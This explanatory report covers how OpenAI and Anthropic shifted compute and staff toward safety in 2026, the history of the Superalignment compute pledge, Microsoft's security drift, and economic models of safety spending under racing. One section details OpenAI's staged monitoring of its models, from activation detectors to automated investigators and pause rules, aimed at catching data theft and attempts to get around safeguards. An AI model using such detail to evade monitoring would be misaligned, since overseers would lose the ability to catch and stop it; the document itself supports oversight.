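The alignment work is less specific. OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models. For example, it is improving reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to better catch unsafe behaviour. It is also training models to be more honest about what they have done. Anthropic said that before using significant new algorithms in training, it would assess how they affect safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting models.

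The 2026 moves are mostly changes to how the companies build their products. They could reduce risk considerably, but they aren't the same as more safety research. A team working on a new way to detect deception might have got no additional chips or staff from them. OpenAI said it was continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research but did not give an amount.

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work before long. If they do, the security programme would need more chips, and some of the engineers who moved to security could return to their old teams.

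### The running cost of monitoring

OpenAI's expanded monitoring is the one part of its response with a published price, the overhead of roughly 20 percent.

Monitoring works in stages because reading everything with a powerful model would cost too much. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the model's tool use, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards.

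OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. If the activity likely violates a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The system therefore needs people on call as well as chips, and some of those people are researchers with other work.

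The effect of monitoring on a training run depends on how much of the run is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which is inference, and the system then updates the model. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips, with 600 generating attempts and 400 doing updates. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used for generating attempts, it takes another 120 chips. If the company has only the original 1,000, the run takes about 12 percent longer.

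Monitoring more activity can raise the total even when the rate doesn't change. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. The new system covers all use of Astra with tools, as well as all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

According to Constantin, OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring overhead. Much of the monitored work is training and evaluation, which has no customer to bill. OpenAI has to take the compute from its other uses or buy more.

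Unlike a pause, this spending continues for as long as the company runs its models under the same rules. It could fall without any loss of safety if engineers make the detectors more accurate, because fewer harmless sessions would then go to the expensive investigators. A drop from 20 to 10 percent could therefore reflect either better engineering or a cutback in safety work, and the percentage alone wouldn't show which.

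### Conditions for going back

OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run, but the August post gave no test score or other standard for how much would be enough. The company restarted the run ten days later. It may well have had good results by then, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the published condition.

Anthropic has delayed pre-training until January and will extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory by then. The date at least gives journalists and investors an occasion to ask what has improved. But the company judges its own progress, and will do so while its competitors continue to train models.

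The conditions for resuming individual jobs are more precise. A paused Astra evaluation can resume in an environment that meets the new security requirements. Engineers can directly test whether a job can reach the internet, but they have no such test for whether a model is aligned enough to train further.

The companies also had to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, the job stops unless the staff on call can show that the alert is false. Anthropic's January condition, as written, also favours caution, since unsatisfactory progress means more delay. If the rules instead required proof of danger before a pause, work would continue in every doubtful case.

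### Temporary and lasting moves

The best-documented moves differ most in how long they last. The companies themselves reported every amount below, and neither OpenAI's post nor the press reports on Amodei's essay mention anyone outside the companies who has verified the moves.

| Resource moved or held back | Amount | Taken from | Safety work it supports | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training time | Two weeks; number of chips undisclosed | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Security of research systems, monitoring | Temporary, over by August 18 |
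| OpenAI: training time | One run; number of chips undisclosed | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations of alignment | Temporary, until August 28 |
| OpenAI: compute | About 20% of the inference monitored | OpenAI's own compute, with no charge to customers | Monitoring | Continuing |
| Anthropic: staff | Dozens, then more than 100 others | For the first group, mainly reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards | Not known |
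| Anthropic: training time | At least six weeks | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Security of model weights, alignment | Until January or later |
| Anthropic: use of new models | 14 days for each new frontier model | Capability research | Security, alignment and other safety work | On trial |

The pauses attracted most of the attention, but they have the shortest effect on how the companies use their resources. Once training resumes, the chips return to their previous use. The companies keep whatever they built in the meantime, such as isolated clusters and monitoring systems, and the cost of running them. The staff moves could have a larger effect than all of this, or the staff could return to their old work after two months.

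Similar moves at other developers would be hard to measure. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies' speed, which doesn't show how either divides its staff. The Future of Life Institute's July survey has no staff numbers for Meta or xAI, so it provides no baseline for later comparisons.

Some observers doubted that OpenAI's pause was about safety. 刘 reports that internet users asked what evidence they would ever see that the new safeguards worked. Others suspected that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. The safety explanation is plausible because the breach was real and OpenAI described its new controls in some detail, but its account doesn't rule out that the delay was also convenient.

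Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could settle some of these questions. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Checking a staff move would require much less access. An evaluator could compare staff lists from October 2026 and June 2027 to see whether the people Anthropic moved were still doing safety work, without learning anything about how the company trains its models.

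## Why shifts inside companies stall or are reversed

The best-documented failure of a shift toward safety is OpenAI's promise of compute for its Superalignment work, which aimed to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Since then, product deadlines, reorganisations, rivals and investors have put pressure on safety work at OpenAI or Anthropic, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

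### A promise without a schedule

OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. A new team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, aimed to solve the core technical problems in those four years. Leike commented that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

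OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 but set no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips. The team would have 2,000 chips throughout at 20 percent a year, or 500 at 5 percent. If most of the allocation came at the end, it might have 100 chips for three years and 1,700 in the last. OpenAI could have claimed that any of these schedules kept its promise, though they would support very different research programmes.

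The post was also unclear about who would get the compute. Its opening lines link the 20 percent to the new team, but later OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many other teams to contribute.

The half-dozen people Kahn interviewed said the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who said executives often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. All these sources were anonymous, and the two reports may partly rely on the same people, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

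Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, but Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. But another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days. If so, the promise had little effect even while Sutskever, the chief scientist, was leading the team.

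Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and reassigned the 25 or so people who remained.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about much stronger future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

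Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to dedicate the 20 percent it had pledged or, failing that, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg's account of his reply includes no figure for the compute allocated so far. Altman wrote on August 1 that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

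Altman's version of the pledge is broader than the original. In the 2023 post, OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. If those efforts also count, the target is much easier to reach. The four years run until July 2027, and the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 might by itself use as much compute as a fifth of the 2023 stock. OpenAI could therefore still meet the pledge's literal terms without ever giving long-term alignment research the compute that Leike's team expected.

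### Competition for the same chips

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, describes how OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind its chatbot.

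Researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused compute, or got too little to validate their ideas. Getting too little can be almost as bad as getting none, because if a method needs 500 chips for a week and its inventor gets 50, the result will probably be too weak to persuade anyone to fund the full test. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. OpenAI also wound down other projects unrelated to language models, according to one person.

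Even senior researchers could fail to get resources for their work. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing language models were more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years.

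Mark Chen rejected this picture, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that don't serve any single product. Chen and the employees could both be right. If improving the next generation of language models counts as foundational research, most of the compute could go to research while an unfashionable idea still gets none.

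None of the ten employees is reported as saying that alignment or security teams lost chips in the code red. Alignment researchers mostly study language models, so the change may have hurt them less than it hurt the video team. The case closest to safety work is that of Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also the product the company was now trying hardest to promote.

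In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman named a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems as OpenAI's two highest priorities, and said the company would not have enough compute even for those two. He was ranking products, so safety research would not have been on the list. But when the leading products can use every available chip, a safety team gets compute only if an executive reserves some for it.

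### Safety teams inside research

In July 2026, Chen told OpenAI staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan counts the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

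A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI had set up the team in October 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that can copy themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). The team also designed measures to reduce those risks.

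OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk. They mostly disagree about whether people who do the same work in different teams still count as a Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic to run the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

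The reported motive matters more for the budget than the structure does, because a safety team that executives regard as secondary would be at risk under any structure. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and Infobae both link the change to a drive to simplify the company. According to Infobae, Altman had asked employees to put ChatGPT and OpenAI's central goals first, and the company was cutting secondary projects.

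Supporters of integration can argue that safety staff have the most influence when they work with the people who train the models. A researcher who finds that a reward model encourages lying can get it changed the same week if the person in charge of training is in the same meeting. A separate team's report might arrive after the run has finished. Altman and Brockman made a version of this case in 2024, when they called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". It got some support in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's research leaders paused risky training runs a month after the merger and gave safety jobs priority when they moved work to secure systems.

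The case against integration concerns competition for chips between the two kinds of work. If safety has its own head and its own 1,000 chips, a research chief who wants 300 of them has to ask, and the head of safety can appeal to the chief executive. If one vice president runs both, she can take the 300 chips from safety without telling anyone outside her division. She could just as easily move 300 chips to safety, so the outcome depends on her judgement and on how her superiors measure her performance. Constantin also objects that no single team now has the whole picture of a model's risks, although having Jain manage all three areas partly addresses this.

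The Superalignment team had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public pledge, and executives still refused its requests, so a separate team is not much protection by itself. The team needed a budget it could spend without asking. Integration removes a protected budget only where one exists, and OpenAI has not shown that its safety teams had one before July 2026 or have one now. A published compute allocation for Jain's teams would be better evidence of their position than the organisation chart.

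### Rivals and the promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

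In the new policy, Anthropic argues more fully that if one developer pauses to build safeguards and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", since no law was going to hold its rivals to the same standard. Whether one company's pause makes the world safer does depend on how its rivals react. But a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise.

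Removing the promise also weakened one incentive to give safety teams resources. Suppose a finished model would earn $100 million a week, and its filters against biological misuse are four weeks from ready. If the company has promised to wait, the delay will cost it $400 million. Executives have a strong commercial reason to send the filter team another 50 engineers, because finishing in two weeks would save $200 million. If the company is free to release the model on time and improve the filters later, that reason disappears.

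The timing of Anthropic's new policy also raised suspicions of pressure from the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. On the day the policy was published, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him an ultimatum over limits on the military use of Claude, according to an Axios report that Futurism cites. A $200 million Pentagon contract was at stake. But those limits covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which have little to do with pausing training, and a company is unlikely to rewrite such a policy in a day. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

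Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. However, Anthropic itself announced that it had removed its promise.

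Anthropic delayed its next model in November anyway, so executives can evidently slow down without a rule that requires it. But they chose not to in August, and a safety team planning a two-year project can't count on either decision.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and the company ended the day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. Nine days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a value closer to $1 trillion. Such swings affect employees who hold shares as well as outside investors, so a decision that slows the next product can now immediately and visibly reduce the wealth of the people who make that decision.

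Other shareholders will find it hard to overrule Anthropic's founders, who planned to keep just over half of the votes on most matters. That gives the company's leaders more freedom than those of most listed companies to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. A listing can also make it easier to raise money, so a company can add staff and chips to safety work without taking them from another team.

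Suppliers may limit that freedom more than shareholders do. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases for the year to September 2027 come to more than twice what it would earn in a year at its pace in the first half of 2026. The chips will cost the same whether they train a new model, serve customers or run alignment experiments, but only some of those uses bring in money. The company can afford a six-week delay, but an open-ended one would probably force it to find new capital or sell some of its capacity.

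Growth also changes who works at a company. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

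OpenAI faces similar pressure before going public. It is preparing for a stock offering that might come in 2027 and could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Some employees see the company's repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

### What departing staff said

When Leike resigned, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. William Saunders (2024), another former employee, told the US Senate that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, and blamed incentives that apply to the whole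 industry.

Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He was writing about himself and society as well as the company, and the quoted passage does not mention a refused budget or a cancelled project, so his post is much weaker evidence about resources than Leike's and Saunders's statements.

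David Robinson, who criticised OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, argued that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries, although losing control of an AI system could do more harm than a single meltdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. If he is right, safety staff may lack time to make their case as much as they lack compute.

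People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of safety staff, and satisfied colleagues rarely publish essays when they leave. Some former employees may also have said less than they wanted to. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included a clause that let the company take back the equity of anyone who criticised it, so a critic might have risked most of their savings. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

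Resignations also reduce a safety team's resources. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. A team that loses half its members can't use all the compute it has, which gives executives a reasonable argument for giving the team less at the next quarterly review.

### Microsoft after its security halt

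Microsoft is an example of what can happen to a crisis-driven shift over two decades. In January 2002, after worms had spread through the company's software, its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all staff a memo called *Trustworthy Computing*. When the company had to choose between new features and security, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The next month, the Windows division stopped developing new features, and about 8,500 people took security training and searched the existing code for flaws. The work took about two months instead of the planned one, and Microsoft put the cost at roughly $100 million.

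Some of the change lasted well beyond the halt. Windows Server 2003, the first server version after the halt, had fewer than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000. From 2004, Microsoft required most of its products to go through the Security Development Lifecycle, which includes analysing likely attacks during design and a final security review before release. The security work no longer depended on developers remembering the crisis, because they could not ship these products without it.

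In 2014 Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group as a separate unit and moved its remaining staff into the cloud and legal divisions. Scott Charney, who led the group, said he had designed the change himself and denied that it showed any loss of commitment. OpenAI's leaders could make much the same defence of their own team mergers.

In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing some of the cryptographic keys that secure customers' logins, after its manual process for replacing them contributed to a major cloud outage. Two years later, hackers linked to China used a key from 2016 to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that its security culture was inadequate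 and that it had drifted away from the priority Bill Gates had given security in 2002. The board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider holding back new cloud features, much as the company had paused Windows development in 2002, until they had made substantial security improvements.

The abandoned key replacements are the most useful detail for AI developers because they show that a safety routine can lapse without anyone deciding that security matters less. The company suspended the replacements after they interrupted its service, and it did not build a substitute. OpenAI's new rule that staff pause a job unless they can quickly dismiss a serious alert could also be suspended after a few false alarms stop expensive training runs.

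The comparison has limits. Microsoft's main business changed from software on customers' own machines to cloud services in the twenty-two years between Gates's memo and the board's report. A company that trains a new frontier model every few months could drift much faster. Microsoft's customers could also see its security fail when hackers broke in, whereas a developer that cuts back on alignment research may see no comparable sign for years.

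Microsoft had started a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and expanded it after the board's report. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, which was almost exactly what Gates had told staff. This time Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security and made security part of every employee's performance review. By September 2024 it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. It did not say how many of them had been doing security work before the initiative began.

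## Which use of compute should pay for more safety research

If a developer wants more compute for safety research and can't get new chips in time, it has to take the compute from customers or from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to compare the two options. He released it in October 2026 as a preprint, a paper shared before peer review, and revised it in November.

Gan imagines a regulator who decides how one developer divides its compute to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a fixed amount and can delay each level of capability by at most 12 months. The 12-month limit represents a rival that would need about a year to catch up.

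### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months. The shares of compute for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i) always add up to one, and capability advances at this pace:

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the work. ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets ε to ½, so four times the compute only doubles the pace.

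Some of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful model exists (state risk), and some comes with each step to a stronger one (step risk). Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which scales both down:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

At the starting safety share of 5 percent, a year of work adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to roughly 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more months before each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes people to each model for longer. In Gan's baseline, what safety researchers learn in the extra time outweighs the longer exposure.

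### Moving ten points of compute

Suppose the developer starts from Gan's usual split and the regulator wants to raise safety research from 5 to 15 percent of compute.

If the ten points come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 40 percent. With ε at ½, the pace drops to √(40/50) = √0.8, or about 89 percent of what it would be with the same model and the same total compute. Dividing 18 months by 0.89 gives just over 20 months, but the true delay is shorter, because the developer's total compute keeps growing and it reaches each level with more chips. Gan's equations give the length of the period, T, in months:

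2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / √0.8

The answer is about 19.3 months, a delay of five or six weeks.

If the ten points come from customers, every model arrives on its original date, but customers lose 22 percent of their compute. Gan values services by multiplying the model's quality by the square root of the compute that customers get. Customers therefore keep √(35/45), or 88 percent, of the value and lose about 12 percent of what they would have had during the takeoff period. The loss in value is smaller than the loss in compute because, under the square root, the last chips are worth less to customers than the average chip.

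Gan's equations also give the other effects of the two moves:

| | Starting shares | Ten points from capability research | Ten points from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Customers | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Length of takeoff period | 18 months | 19.3 months | 18 months |
| Services lost, as a share of those in the original 18 months | None | About 13% or 24% | About 12% |
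| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | About 53% | About 57% |

Taking the compute from capability research lowers the risk a little more. Customers keep their 45 percent of the compute but are still worse off, because they wait longer for better models. Their loss is 13 or 24 percent, depending on what the developer can do with its chips after the takeoff period.

### When capability research should pay

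Gan assumes that capability research no longer needs its half of the compute after the takeoff period. If customers can use all of the freed chips right away, their share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent. Cutting capability research by ten percentage points delays that jump as well as the better models, and customers lose 24 percent. If they can't use more than 45 percent, the cut only delays the better models, and they lose 13 percent.

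Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that share of compute after the takeoff period, the compute for extra safety research should come from customer use. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

He calculates this with lost services limited to 11.5 percent, which allows a safety share of 14.8 percent using compute taken from customers. Taking one more point from capability research then removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers. If customers can later use every chip, taking the point from research also loses 68 percent more services, so taking it from customers removes more hazard per unit of services lost. If customers can use at most 45 percent of the chips, taking the point from research loses 6 percent fewer services, so research is the better source on both measures.

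Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, based on the 73 percent of the company's compute spending that did not serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, Gan finds that it should give up compute for safety even if customers could eventually use all the compute, because losing a percentage point delays a larger research programme less. But not all of the 73 percent is research, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. The equivalent figure for 2025 was just below 64 percent, so the recommendation can change within a year and is a weak basis for a permanent rule.

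How fast extra compute loses value for customers matters at least as much. If Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, value falls off faster, the break-even point rises above 100 percent, and the compute for safety should always come from capability research. If he uses a power of three quarters, the break-even point falls to 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers even when they could never use more than their original 45 percent. Estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI output support cutting capability research instead, but they cover only short-run responses.

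The better source of compute also depends on how much safety research is added. Once the limit on lost services passes about 30 percent, taking the next point from capability research does less harm in every case, because customers have so little compute left that losing more hurts them badly.

### Why early spending goes further

Raising safety research to a constant 14.8 percent of compute, with the extra taken from customer services, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Gan lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss of services by changing only the timing. His best schedule puts more than a third of compute into safety research at the start, then cuts the share in steps until it returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale, at about month 15. A much simpler schedule, with 26 percent for roughly the first year and 5 percent after that, lowers the probability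 to 52 percent.

Safety research done early takes less away from customers because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. The knowledge also protects against every later model. A developer that waits for a serious incident before moving compute to safety research therefore takes more away from customers and gets protection against fewer models.

Part of the advantage of spending early comes from a questionable assumption. In the baseline, learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips, so a third of the compute in month 1 produces as much knowledge as a third in month 18, when the stock is nearly eight times as large. If alignment experiments need large absolute amounts of compute, the case for waiting is stronger. Gan shows that one reason for spending early then weakens or disappears, although early knowledge still protects against more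 of the danger.

### Where the risk figures come from

The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in a worked example about regulation. The group judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. Nobody has measured that productivity, and his choice of 40 percent assumes that safety research is quite effective.

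Gan treats a starting risk of 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the calculation from 25 percent, where the best schedule that takes compute from customers cuts the risk to 14 percent. He notes that surveys report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. From 5 percent, the same schedule cuts the risk to 2.6 percent. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research doesn't change with the starting risk, so it is more robust than any of the risk figures.

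The benefit depends heavily on how well safety research works. If the research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stay the same, the probability of catastrophe in the model starts at 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it by about one percentage point. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period, the same share leaves the probability above 99 percent. Gan checked his calculations with several independent methods but says these checks do not validate the risks he assumed.

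In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft under his direction. He says that he checked all the output, and he takes responsibility for the content. A replication by another economist would still be useful.

### Why one developer may spend too little

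A developer could accept every number in Gan's model and still not follow his advice, because the regulator in the model only wants to prevent a catastrophe, while a developer also wants to beat its rivals.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model this conflict as a contest between developers for a prize. Each developer splits its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone.

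Suppose two developers each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and there is an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Each developer's expected share of the prize is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. One of them then moves some compute to safety, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 82 percent but lowers its own chance of winning to 48 percent. Its expected share falls to 39.4 percent, while its rival's rises to 42.6 percent. The developer that moved compute is worse off, even though the combined expected share rises from 80 to 82 percent.

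In this example, the move benefits the developer if it would lose more than about a third of the prize's value in a disaster, in addition to the prize itself. Executives who expect that a disaster would kill them have a selfish reason to spend more on safety, so a race doesn't push safety spending to zero.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an earlier and starker model. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The safety level is also the developer's chance of avoiding disaster. If one developer has a capability of 0.8 and its rival has 0.6 and takes no precautions, the leader can win only by keeping its safety level below 0.2. With a lead of 0.05, it would have to accept more than a 95 percent chance of disaster.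 The game has only one round, so nobody can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, so it leaves out safety work that makes a product better.

Jensen and colleagues make that trade-off adjustable. In their model, the odds of a safe outcome rise with safety compute and fall as performance improves. When safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, doubling the compute spent on each raises the odds by about 19 percent if better performance makes safety only slightly harder to achieve, but lowers them by about 16 percent if it makes safety much harder. A developer that keeps its safety share constant while its compute doubles could therefore end up with a more dangerous model, a possibility that Gan's baseline mostly leaves out.

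Making compute cheaper for the more careful developer can also reduce overall safety. Jensen and colleagues find that this often happens when that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy does improve safety, since the recipient gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about the race. They got these results by solving their model for many chosen values, and they say the results are not strict mathematical proofs. In the model, no developer can enter or leave the race, and the prize is fixed. A real developer with a huge lead might still hurry because a more capable AI system earns more.

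Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more AI developers shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers could therefore reduce the risk in some circumstances. But the first result assumes the industry's resources are fixed, and its compute has been growing very fast. When each firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk can rise or fall depending on market size.

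Gan estimates the size of the effect in his companion paper. In his model, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule on the share of compute they put into research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. These numbers need even more caution than his others. Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would put half their compute into research, and no strength produces that result if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the starting risk is below about 12 percent. He also holds safety spending fixed, so the paper explains why developers go too fast, not why they spend too little on safety.

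Experiments with people give some support to the idea behind these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and they tended to copy their opponent's choice from the previous round. They were playing a simplified game and had much less at stake than a company's executives do.

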